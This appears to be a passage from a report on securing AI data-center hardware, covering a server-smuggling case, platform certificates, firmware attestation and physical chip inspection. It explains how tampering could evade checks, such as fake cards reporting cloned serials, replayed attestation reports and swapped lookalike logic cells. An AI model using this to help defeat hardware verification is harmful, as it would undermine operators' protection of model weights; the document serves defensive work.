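A lawful buyer could therefore receive a server containing an undeclared radio device and have no way to tell whether it was a police tracker or a spy's implant. If a license required operators to report every unexplained component, the licensing agency would need a confidential way to ask the police whether the component was theirs. Trackers that the shipper declares and the buyer expects would avoid this problem for ordinary deliveries.

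### Serial numbers moved with a hair dryer

A smuggling case shows how little a label proves. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on. The company still had to show inspectors that it had the servers, so the defendants filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

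The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025, but its auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at the front company's expense, according to prosecutors cited in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them.

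One of the two, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the Commerce inspection took place in December 2025 and that the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the officer. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when the indictment became public. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which told Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

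These inspectors were looking for missing servers rather than altered ones, and the people showing them around were allegedly the culprits. A cluster operator usually wants to find tampering, but one who could lose a license might want to hide a failed inspection, and an inspector who reads stickers would be just as easy to fool. The remedy in either case is to switch the machine on and check that it can prove its identity with a secret key, which a dummy that doesn't work can't do.

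### Platform certificates

A component record lets the buyer make that check for the machine and compare the parts inside. The usual form is the platform certificate, a signed factory record of the components in a particular machine. It depends on a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with a secret key that never leaves it. The record works as follows:

1. After assembly, a program at the factory reads out the machine's parts and notes their makers, models and serial numbers.
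2. The manufacturer adds the identity of the TPM in that machine and signs the whole list. This ties the list to a single machine.
3. The buyer obtains the certificate, either from storage in the machine or from the manufacturer's website, and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
4. The buyer's software sends the machine a challenge, typically a fresh random number. Only a chip with the right secret key can give the correct answer, so a certificate copied from another server fails here.
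5. The software reads out the parts again and compares them with the signed list.

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) advises organizations to run such a test on every machine at the receiving dock, on an isolated network. Until they can fully automate the test, they may have to test a random sample. The purchase contract should treat any machine that fails as defective, so that the buyer can return it. Buyers have to ask for a TPM and platform certificates when they order, because a TPM is typically an extra on servers and some makers also charge extra for the certificates.

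Legitimate changes, such as a reseller adding memory or a technician replacing a dead drive, complicate the comparison. The standard provides for a "delta" certificate, a signed supplement that records what changed. The NSA wants purchase contracts to require one from every reseller that alters a machine. These certificates matter for AI clusters because several firms may work on a rack before the operator gets it. If one server in a hundred had an undocumented repair, a delivery of a thousand would produce ten false alarms, and staff may then check later mismatches less carefully.

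### What NIST tested

The most detailed public trial of component records is NIST's guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022). Its aim was to show that an ordinary organization could check its computers with existing products and free software. The participating companies supplied the hardware, which included Dell, HP and Lenovo laptops, a Dell PowerEdge R650 server, an HPE ProLiant DL360 server, a server built on an Intel board, and three 18-terabyte Seagate drives. The equipment list contains no AI accelerators.

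The makers solved the problem in somewhat different ways. Dell's server keeps its certificate and secret key in the baseboard management controller. Dell's checking tool works offline and stops if the signature or the answer to the challenge is wrong, before comparing any parts. Intel puts the records on a website, where the buyer enters the machine's serial number and downloads a file that includes batch and lot numbers. HPE's server has an additional identity key that nobody can export from its TPM. Seagate's drives have their own keys, so a drive can prove it is genuine without relying on the server.

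All these machines passed their acceptance tests and went into an inventory that the team monitored for later changes. The team then tested the checks by giving Intel's tool the parts file of a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate. The tool rejected both. In another test, the team changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the monitoring system detected the change. When someone took the cover off an HP laptop, a sensor disabled the laptop until an administrator unlocked it.

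None of these tests involved actually swapping a part, such as replacing a card in a server, and nobody tried to cheat the system. Diamond and colleagues describe the work as neither a comprehensive test nor an exercise with simulated attackers, and warn that it cannot identify every weakness. Some of the tools were proofs of concept, and the NSA's validation software was for testing and development only. The trial therefore shows that the records work when everyone is honest and a part is simply wrong, but it provides hardly any evidence about how they would hold up against a skilled opponent.

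Such an opponent would probably attack the comparison in step 5. The TPM can prove that this is the right machine, but it doesn't examine the other parts. The software identifies most of them from data the machine reports, and either a part or altered firmware that relays its data can make those reports false.

### A network card swapped in transit

Suppose a server leaves the factory with a network card whose serial number is 1001. The platform certificate lists the card's maker, model and serial number. While the server is in a warehouse overnight, a thief opens it, tampers with the card, and replaces the seal on the lid with a good copy. The next morning, the operator's staff find nothing wrong with the seal and compare the server's components with the certificate. Whether the comparison reveals the tampering depends on how much effort the thief put into hiding it.

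| What the thief leaves in the server | Result of the comparison | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Another card of the same model, numbered 2002 | Mismatch: the operator returns the server | – |
| A fake card that reports the number 1001 | Match | A challenge to a secret key in the card, if the genuine model has one |
| The original card with altered firmware | Match | A signed firmware report |
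| The original card with an extra chip soldered on | Match | X-ray or electrical tests |

Comparing each card's number with the component records catches a thief who swaps a card without faking its number. Once the software is in place, checking every machine in the delivery takes almost no effort. To pass the check, a thief would have to find out the original card's number and build a replacement that reports it, which someone with only spare parts could not do but a spy service could.

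Keys in the individual parts would close much of the gap. With Seagate's drives, for example, the server sends the drive a challenge, the drive signs it, and the server checks the signature against Seagate's certificate. The SPDM standard lets other components do the same. In its guide, the NSA expects such protocols to make it possible to check thousands of internal parts across an organization, and advises buyers to prefer parts that support them. For an AI cluster, requiring this support is probably the most useful single term in a purchase contract, because the network cards and drives handle the model's weights.

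### Counterfeits

In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military's supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Most of the cases it traced led back to China. Many of the parts were old chips pulled from scrapped circuit boards, cleaned and relabeled as new. They had ended up in military aircraft, usually after passing through several small distributors, none of which knew where the parts had originally come from.

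Congress had already responded in the defense act for fiscal year 2012. Under the rules that followed, large defense contractors must run a system to detect and avoid counterfeit electronic parts. They must buy from the original maker or an authorized dealer where they can, and trace parts back to the maker. With some exceptions, they must pay to replace any counterfeits they let through. A license could sensibly copy this last rule, because it gives the firm that chooses the supplier a reason to vet it. Contractors and agencies share reports of suspect parts through a joint database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which NIST names as one of the few sources a government buyer could consult.

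Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, ran at least 19 companies that sold fake Cisco network equipment through online shops and directly to customers. Most of the devices were older or cheaper models from China that counterfeiters had altered to look like new and expensive ones. Hospitals, schools and the US military bought them, and some ended up in systems that supported combat aircraft. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments over eight years. When Cisco sent Aksoy letters telling him to stop, he responded with forged documents. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024.

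Both parts of the custody approach failed in that case. The paperwork was forged, and the counterfeiters had added components to some of the devices to get around Cisco's authenticity checks. They did this to make a sale, so an operator can't assume that only a state would bother to defeat such a check. Many of the fakes broke down or malfunctioned, which is how customers noticed them, but a spy would take care to supply a card that works.

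Newly built accelerator racks are a poor target for this trade because few companies can make them and most come straight from an authorized integrator. Spare parts, optical modules, cables and second-hand equipment are riskier because operators buy them in a hurry, from more sellers, and often after the pre-commissioning inspection.

### The limits of a bill of materials

A hardware bill of materials is a list of everything in a product. The NSA regards the component list in a platform certificate as one. Fuller versions list not only cards and drives but also the chips on each board and the companies that made them. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for such lists, with a common way to name components, so that buyers could compare lists from different suppliers.

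A bill of materials, however detailed, records only what a supplier believes or claims it installed. If a foundry adds a hardware Trojan to a network chip, the chip still has its normal part number, and the card maker will list it in good faith. The server maker signs the list and the buyer finds a perfect match, but this shows only that the bad part is the one the factory installed. The same happens if a dishonest card maker lists its own malicious part as genuine.

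An implant that doesn't respond to the factory's software will be missing from both the factory's component list and the buyer's later reading, so the two will still match. Voltage regulators and cables often don't respond to the software either, although a fuller bill of materials may include them by name.

Component lists are more useful after someone has found a bad part. If a laboratory discovers a backdoor in one batch of a power controller, an operator without records would have to open every server to find the affected ones. If the bill of materials includes batch numbers, as Intel's files do for some components, the operator can search a database and isolate those machines the same day.

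## Firmware attestation

Tampering with the firmware of a genuine network card doesn't change its serial number, so the card still matches the factory's component records. Attestation could expose the change. The card measures the firmware it is running, signs the measurement with a secret key that should never leave the chip, and sends it to a computer that compares it with the correct values.

The companies that build and run data centers have done the most to promote this idea. Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel and other firms contributed to *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center equipment. They argue that cloud providers need more than purchase agreements to be sure their equipment is secure. Under their design, a server automatically checks its own parts, and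 can do so at any time from manufacture to disposal.

The main argument for firmware attestation is that it takes less work than physical inspection. Someone has to X-ray each board, but many current chips already contain the keys and measurement code that attestation needs, and one computer can check all of them over a network. NVIDIA says its attestation service can handle data centers with thousands of accelerators without slowing down.

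### Refusing bad firmware and recording what ran

Secure boot stops a device from running firmware that lacks the maker's signature. However, an attacker could reinstall an old release with a known security hole, because its signature is still valid. Makers therefore give releases a security version number, and the device refuses anything below a stored minimum. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* says the company's BMCs check both the signature and this kind of number before installing an update to the BMC, the BIOS or the programmable logic chips.

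However, secure boot gives the operator little evidence that its checks ran. A server that starts normally may have passed every check, or someone may have switched the checks off, as NVIDIA's researchers did through a BMC.

Measured boot keeps a record and refuses nothing. Each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the hash in the TPM, the small security chip that platform certificates also rely on. Software can't overwrite the TPM's registers. It can only add to them, and the TPM combines each new measurement with the value already there:

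new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Nobody can reverse a good hash, so a malicious program can't remove the entry that an earlier program made about it. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. Changing any program, or the order in which the programs run, changes the final value. In the switch trays of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA uses one register for the core start-up firmware and another for security settings. Switching off secure boot would change the second register's value.

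NIST's guide SP 800-193 sets the usual standard for protecting firmware. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of that guide, points out that one machine may contain tens or even hundreds of small controllers with firmware of their own, and that an attack on them could ruin the machine permanently. NIST published the final version in May 2018. It asks three things of a device:

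- **Protection:** the device accepts only genuine updates and keeps its firmware and important settings safe from other changes.
- **Detection:** the device notices when its firmware or settings have changed anyway.
- **Recovery:** the device can restore a good copy.

According to the firmware company AMI, a machine is "resilient" only if all its critical devices meet all the SP 800-193 guidelines, so one weak controller can disqualify it. Supermicro says its servers follow the guidelines and keep two backup copies each of the BIOS, BMC and logic-chip firmware.

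A server can detect and repair altered firmware without anyone noticing. This is convenient in daily operation but a problem for an inspector, because a server that repaired its own BMC on arrival may have been tampered with in transit. The operator should read the recovery logs of new machines before clearing them. Attestation adds a check by a computer outside the device.

### One exchange with a network card

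Devices and the computers that check them need a common language, and most new hardware uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a set of messages from the industry body DMTF. The checking computer, or verifier, may be a separate server or a trusted BMC. With a network card, the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier looks up which card should be in the server and asks it for its certificates.
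2. The card returns a chain of certificates. Each one vouches for the next, from a root certificate that belongs to the manufacturer down to the card's own key. The verifier checks every signature and finds out whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier sends the card a fresh random number, or nonce.
4. The card's root of trust signs the firmware measurements and the nonce together.
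5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the operator admits the card. If not, the operator can repair it, isolate it or disable it.

Without the nonce, a thief could record a clean report from the card, alter the firmware, and replay the report, with its valid signature, whenever someone asked for one. Because the signature also covers the nonce, a report recorded for one nonce is useless for another. NVIDIA's switch trays accept 256-bit nonces, and the chance that a verifier picks the same one twice is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>.

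In one of the commands NVIDIA provides for these trays, the nonce is optional, and the tray's BMC generates one if the operator doesn't supply it. Operators should always supply their own, because an intruder who controls the BMC could otherwise choose a nonce for which they already have a clean report.

A dishonest card could also try to lie about its measurements. If the altered firmware did the measuring, it could simply report the hash of the original. Layered device identity makes this much harder. In the usual scheme, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), the chip starts with a secret that no other chip has. Code fixed in the silicon hashes the next program, uses the hash to compute a new secret for that program, and then locks the first secret away until the next restart:

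secret for the next program = hash(current secret, hash of the next program)

The device derives its signing keys from these secrets, and the lower layer writes the program's hash into the certificate for the new key. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and a certificate that contains a different hash. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists two firmware identities in the reports of the company's ConnectX-8 card that should match those in the card's certificates. This scheme depends on the first secret staying secret and the first code being sound, and attackers have had some success against such protections.

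The factory that installs the first keys is another weak point. The Open Compute Project's specification tells designers to assume that the manufacturing network is fully compromised, and calls for an audit of how many certificates the factory signs. If a plant made 10,000 chips and signed 10,050 certificates, the extra fifty may be false identities that someone could sell.

### What a match shows

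The verifier gets its reference values from a reference integrity manifest, a signed file that lists the correct measurements for one firmware release. NVIDIA's manifests for network devices use CoRIM, a format that the internet standards body IETF has not yet finished, so NVIDIA warns that these manifests may change. An IETF wiki page shows that NVIDIA's online catalog has manifests for accelerator, network card and switch firmware.

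A ConnectX-8 report contains 20 values, excluding reserved slots, and the manifest covers 17 of them. These include hashes of the firmware, hashes of the settings chosen by NVIDIA and by the server maker, and several version numbers. One value records whether anyone has used a debug token, a signed permission that support staff or engineers can load onto the card. The manifest lists this value as zero, so a card on which a token has been used fails the comparison even if its firmware is genuine.

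Of the three values outside the manifest, two are specific to the individual card and can't have a common reference. The third is the card's minimum security version, which an operator should check anyway because it determines which old releases the card would still accept. NVIDIA advises ignoring measurements that have no reference value on its switch trays, but a verifier that did the same for the network card would miss a minimum that was set too low.

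When every value matches, the operator knows that the card has a certified key and reports the firmware the maker expects. That firmware may still have flaws, as did the BMC firmware that NVIDIA's researchers broke into. And if a corrupt engineer added a backdoor to an official release, the maker would sign a manifest for the backdoored version.

### Which parts can report in 2026

NVIDIA's own products are the clearest case, since the company makes most of the important parts in its racks and publishes documentation for them.

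| Part | Products that can attest | Who signs the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | GB200 switch trays; Supermicro servers with remote attestation | NVIDIA for its trays, Supermicro for its servers |
| Host firmware | GB200 switch trays; Supermicro servers with remote attestation | NVIDIA for its trays, Supermicro for its servers |
| Accelerators | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data center models | NVIDIA |
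| Network cards | ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 | NVIDIA |
| Data processing units (network cards with their own processors) | BlueField-3 | NVIDIA |
| Switches | GB200 switch trays; NVLink 6 switch chips; some InfiniBand switches, through a TPM | NVIDIA |

The list of network products comes from NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but a listed model may not support attestation in every version. When NVIDIA introduced attestation for ConnectX-7, it worked only on secure versions of the card with production certificates installed. A buyer therefore has to order the right version and test it.

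Each accelerator also needs compatible firmware and driver versions, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations. The accelerator's report has one manifest for its stored firmware and another labeled "driver". The "driver" manifest covers firmware that the driver loads into the accelerator, not the driver program itself, according to the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The operator therefore needs a separate check for the driver and the rest of the host's software.

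Some parts have firmware but no way to sign a report about it. NVIDIA's switch manual lists firmware for a programmable logic chip that is not among the attesting parts of the GB200 switch tray. The controllers and power supplies in the rack's power shelves have updatable firmware, but NVIDIA's acceptance procedure has staff check only the version numbers. Cables, fans and voltage regulators generally can't sign anything, nor can most optical modules. For all of these parts, the operator has to rely on the component records and physical inspection.

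### NVIDIA as maker and judge

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The first distributes manifests, and the second reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, does the whole comparison for the customer. A server sends its accelerator's signed report and receives a signed verdict. The verdict's fields, listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, include whether the measurements matched and, if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, the reason. Other software can read the verdict and withhold a model's weights until the accelerator has passed.

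According to NVIDIA, a successful check proves that the accelerator is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. Both conclusions depend on NVIDIA's own records, because NVIDIA makes the device, certifies its key, and decides which firmware counts as correct. Customers can write their own verifiers, but these still need NVIDIA's data. Intel offers a competing service that can check NVIDIA accelerators, but even its local verifier takes the manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA. A licensing agency with its own verifier could catch an error in the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values, but it could not tell whether those values were false.

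The online service also creates problems for a secret or isolated site. NVIDIA collects the customer's internet address and the unique identity of each accelerator. It also announced that customers would need an account key to use the services from August 15, 2025. Under the draft SL5 standard, the protected network stays disconnected from all outside networks, so a site following the standard would have to download the manifests and recent certificate information elsewhere and carry them in.

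The Open Compute Project's specification lets a device's owner issue an alternative certificate for the device's identity key, which makes the owner less dependent on the maker. An operator could certify every key in a rack after accepting it, then confirm in later checks that the devices are the same ones that passed the first inspection. But the operator would still need the maker's reference values after each firmware update.

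### Opening the root of trust and the firmware to outsiders

Two projects from the same industry group try to reduce the amount that customers have to take on faith.

Caliptra is a free, open design for a root of trust that chip companies can build into their processors, accelerators and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022. It takes care of the chip's identity, its measurements and its signed reports, in a layered scheme like the one above. Because the design and its firmware are public, outside researchers can look for mistakes in them, which they can't easily do with a company's private design. Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* describes the division of labor. Caliptra handles secure boot and attestation, and other devices on the board can handle updates, protection and recovery. (Lattice sells a chip for those other jobs.)

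Even when a design is open, a particular chip may not contain a faithful copy of it. The chip company may connect the block badly, or someone at the foundry may alter it. Caliptra also can't help with chips that already exist, because designers have to include it before manufacture. A license could therefore require it only in future hardware.

The second project deals with flaws that a matching hash can't reveal. Under S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which the Open Compute Project launched in 2023, a device maker hires a security firm from an approved list to review its firmware, including the source code. The firm writes a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities that remain. Customers can read it without seeing the maker's code.

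An operator can combine such a review with attestation. If the hash in the device's signed report matches the one in the review, the device is running code that an independent expert has read. The reviewer and the device have to hash the same part of the firmware, or the operator needs a way to relate one hash to the other. A match with the review is much better evidence than a match with the maker's manifest alone. The review would also have a fair chance of catching flaws like those in the BMC firmware, which NVIDIA's researchers found without access to the source code.

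However, the maker still chooses and pays the reviewer, and a skilled insider may hide a backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake. A server with 21 firmware entries, such as the DGX B300, would also need many reviews, and every update makes at least one out of date. Since many updates fix security holes, a rule that only reviewed firmware may run could force operators to leave a known hole open while they wait for the reviewer. It would be wiser to require full reviews for the BMC and the roots of trust, and to allow urgent fixes to run before their review is finished.

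### An acceptance run for one rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a predecessor of the Vera Rubin rack, is a good example because NVIDIA has published how the rack's switch trays report. The rack has 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays and 8 power shelves. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, which NVIDIA says is not comprehensive, has staff compare firmware version numbers with an official list but has no step for collecting signed reports. An operator who relied on the checklist alone would accept the thief's network card, because altered firmware can report any version number.

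Suppose that the operator goes further and questions everything in the rack that can sign a report. In NVIDIA's own version of the rack, and with one report each for the BMC and the host firmware of a compute tray, the count is as follows:

| Source of the reports | Signed reports |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | 72 |
| BlueField-3 data processing units | 36 |
| BMCs and host firmware in 18 compute trays | 36 |
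| Five parts in each of 9 switch trays | 45 |
| One TPM in each of 9 switch trays | 9 |
| **Total** | **270** |

The five parts in a switch tray are the BMC, the host processor's firmware, two switch chips and an FPGA, a logic chip that firmware can reconfigure. Each has a root of trust with its own key. The BMC collects the five reports and passes them on. A compromised BMC could withhold reports but could not forge them without the keys. The TPM's report, which covers the early start-up of the switch's operating system, is not available through the BMC. Staff have to fetch it over a different management network, so a verifier that queries only the BMC will miss it.

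Before the run, the operator downloads the signed manifests for the firmware releases specified in the order. The operator also gets the list of expected devices, which must come from the factory's records and not from the rack. If a switch tray lists four parts instead of five, the verifier should count the missing part as a failure, because an intruder could otherwise hide an altered part by leaving it out. The verifier then sends 270 different nonces and checks the responses. If every device had as many comparable values as a ConnectX-8, the verifier would make 4,590 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

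Suppose that 269 reports pass but the one from the FPGA in switch tray 4 fails. According to the maintenance log, a technician updated the tray's BMC the day before. NVIDIA's BMC update package always includes an FPGA image, and the package's manifest has values for both, so operators have to update the two together unless the FPGA image is unchanged. Perhaps the FPGA update failed.

This explanation is easy to test because it predicts an exact value. If it is right, the FPGA's hash will match the manifest of the previous release. The operator's staff should proceed in this order:

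1. They keep the tray disconnected from the rest of the cluster, and save the signed report and, if possible, a copy of the stored firmware. Reinstalling the firmware would destroy the evidence.
2. They search the older signed manifests for the hash. In this case they find it, so the FPGA is running a genuine earlier release.
3. They check whether that release has known security holes, because a thief could have put it there on purpose. They also ask the technician to confirm the log entry, and compare the hash with the one the tray reported at the factory, if there is a record.
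4. They install the complete package, restart the tray, and send a new nonce. Both parts should now match the new manifest.

If the hash matches no release that NVIDIA has ever signed, the tray goes to a laboratory and a spare takes its place, regardless of what is in the maintenance log. The same applies if the mismatch returns after a clean installation. NVIDIA may be able to identify the unrecognized firmware as a special build for one customer, but the operator should want that confirmed in a signed manifest, not just an email.

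An unfinished firmware update can also cause a harmless mismatch. NVIDIA expects the two switch chips in a tray to run the same firmware, except for a short time during an update when one is ahead of the other. Each part in the tray also stores two copies of its firmware, and the tray matches the manifest only if those copies are identical, so it fails if an update has reached only one of them. Waiting for the update to finish should resolve both mismatches.

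A hardware repair can cause a healthy accelerator to fail attestation. On some Hopper accelerators, NVIDIA permanently disabled faulty memory channels so that customers could keep using the chips. The repair changed the hardware measurements, and older drivers did not recognize the new values. NVIDIA told customers that the resulting failures were not a security problem and that driver version 550.127.05 or later would fix them. An operator should test this explanation by upgrading the driver before dismissing a failure. If the accelerator then passes, the repair was probably the cause. If it still fails, it should stay out of service.

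When all nine switch trays fail in the same way, a wrong manifest or a botched update is more likely than nine separate break-ins. But an attacker who compromised the integrator's update server could also cause the same failure on every tray, so the operator still has to find the hash in a signed manifest.

All 270 reports describe what is running now, so none shows how a device would react to bad firmware. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues would have operators test this on a sample of accelerators before accepting the delivery. Operators would try to load unsigned firmware, which the accelerators should reject even when the request comes from someone with full control of the host. They would also check that the host can't read the accelerators' protected memory. An accelerator that accepts unsigned firmware fails the test, even if it reports perfect measurements. The fault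 is probably in the design, so the operator should suspect every other accelerator of that model.

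## Physical inspection of boards and chips

An accelerator that rejects unsigned firmware and sends a valid attestation report can still contain a hardware Trojan, because altering a circuit does not change the firmware or the secret key. Supporters of physical inspection therefore argue that someone has to examine the hardware itself.

Under the NSA's 2023 guidance on reconfigurable chips for important defense systems, a cryptographic identity check is enough to rule out counterfeits at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3 the agency requires physical inspection in all cases, because a chip would still have the right key after someone added a malicious part inside its package or a malicious circuit to its silicon. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that malicious firmware might also hide its own changes from attestation. They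 suggest that inspectors may have to scan the memory that holds the first start-up code, although they expect attestation to catch less sophisticated changes.

The methods below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The cheap ones can be used on every board in a delivery, while the expensive ones are practical for a few samples at most.

| Method | What it can find | Does the part survive? |
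|---|---|---|
| Comparing photographs with a known-good board | Extra, missing or relabeled parts on the surface | Yes |
| X-ray | Parts hidden under others or inside the board, extra dies in a package | Yes |
| Electrical and power tests | Devices attached to wires, added circuits that are active during the test | Yes |
| Infrared imaging through the silicon | A wrong die or a large added circuit | Yes |
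| Removing layers for electron microscopy | Single changed logic cells, if they look different | No |
| X-ray imaging at a particle accelerator | Wiring a few nanometers wide, in a tiny volume | In principle |

### Checks that leave the hardware intact

Inspectors photograph both sides of the board and use software to compare the pictures with those of a known-good board. Untampered boards of the same model also differ, because makers switch between equivalent capacitors or regulators when one runs out, so inspectors need the maker's list of permitted substitutes. Photographs don't show what is under heat sinks, and a doctored chip with the right markings will look normal.

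A 3D X-ray machine takes images from many angles and computes slices through the board, which can reveal a chip buried between its layers. For chips that have a secure identity, the NSA wants a visual check and a 3D X-ray of a sample, to look for anything added inside the package. However, ordinary X-ray machines can't resolve transistors, so they can't show changes to the chip's circuit.

Testers can look for the electrical side effects of added hardware. A chip spliced into the wires between the baseboard management controller and its firmware memory slightly changes how signals travel along them. A circuit added inside a chip draws power, so testers can run the same program on a suspect chip and a known-good one and compare their power use. But no two genuine chips use exactly the same power, and that variation can easily hide the power drawn by a Trojan of a few hundred transistors among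 billions.

Testers can also try to activate a Trojan. *COVERT* (2026) uses a statistical method to try this on off-the-shelf chips by provoking events inside the processor. But an attacker can choose a very rare trigger. If a Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second may need 585 years to find it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine electrical testing because it is cheap, but only as a complement to looking at the chip.

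Infrared light passes through silicon, and large processors usually sit upside down in their packages, so an infrared camera can image the circuit through the back of the chip once the cooler is off. The engineer Andrew Huang developed a technique of this kind for packaged chips, but it is not sharp enough to show individual logic cells, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*. It could still expose a counterfeit with the wrong die inside. The method may not work on future chips, because newer processes such as Intel's 18A put power wiring on the back of the silicon, where it blocks the view.

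### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

To see individual logic cells, a laboratory has to destroy the chip. Technicians grind and etch away the silicon from the back until they reach the lowest layer, where the transistors are. A scanning electron microscope then takes thousands of overlapping pictures, and software joins them into one image. Designers build most of a chip's logic from a library of a few hundred standard cells, each doing a simple operation such as AND or NOT, so the software can compare every cell in the image with the cell the design file specifies.

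The best-known public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), in which a research team split into two sides. They used four chips that one of the researchers had designed, each from a different generation of manufacturing. The red team made ten changes for each chip at random positions. In four places, it put a working cell where there should have been filler, and in six it replaced one working cell with another. The blue team then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

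The chips had already been made, so the red team altered the design files instead. This makes little difference, because the comparison is only meant to find mismatches between the chips and the files.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
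| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Dirt affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers were cautiously optimistic and expected a clean room, a better microscope and better software to improve the results.

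The overall score of 37 out of 40 overstates how well the method works, because the added cells were easy to find. Replaced cells were subtler, and the method caught only half of them on the 28-nanometer chip, the most modern of the four. All three misses were on that chip. Current accelerators are all made with processes several generations newer than 28 nanometers.

Size is another obstacle. The team imaged less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip in 36 hours. NVIDIA's H100 processor covers 814 square millimeters, so one microscope working at that speed would need about three and a half years to image its lowest layer, and people would have to check about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's smaller features would also require even sharper images. Coarse images are much faster to take but lose the detail needed to see small changes. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan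 Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times for one small, old chip ranging from minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the microscope's settings.

### Cells that look alike

Puschner's red team chose its changes at random, which a real attacker would not do. Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, reexamined the same images to see what a careful attacker could achieve. They wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometers came from poor images or from the cells themselves.

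The researchers compared cells by their vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. To remove noise, they lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the dots that appeared in most of the examples. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, since an attacker can swap such cells without moving anything else.

In the 28-nanometer library, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of dots. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer library had none, though it came close. Most of the lookalikes had opposite functions. For example, one cell might pass a signal on unchanged while the other inverted it. Sharper pictures will not solve this problem, because the cells have the same layout of vias. The researchers expect more lookalikes in newer processes, although they have data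 from only one chip of each generation.

They then showed that swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometer version of a small processor design called Ibex, without changing the wiring, made the privilege check always pass. Any program could then read the secret keys in protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture this chip, and they admit that the change would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to do something forbidden. A Trojan that stayed hidden in normal use would need a trigger, many more swapped cells and a more skillful attacker.

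The new comparison method found all 24 replaced cells from the original contest, including the three that the first team had missed, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometers from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometers, however, it raised over 5,000 false alarms instead of 6, because bright specks in the images resembled vias. Designers can also avoid using lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues barred nine types of cell from the 28-nanometer design, the chip's area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

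A license could therefore require accelerator makers to keep lookalike cells out of the root of trust and other security circuits. This would cost almost nothing in a new design, but it wouldn't help with chips already on sale.

### Trojans that add no logic cells

Some Trojans change only a chip's dopants, the small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Becker (2013) presented Trojans that change the dopants in a few transistors so that their output is stuck at 0 or 1. These Trojans don't swap any cells, and they leave every wire and visible shape as the designer drew it.

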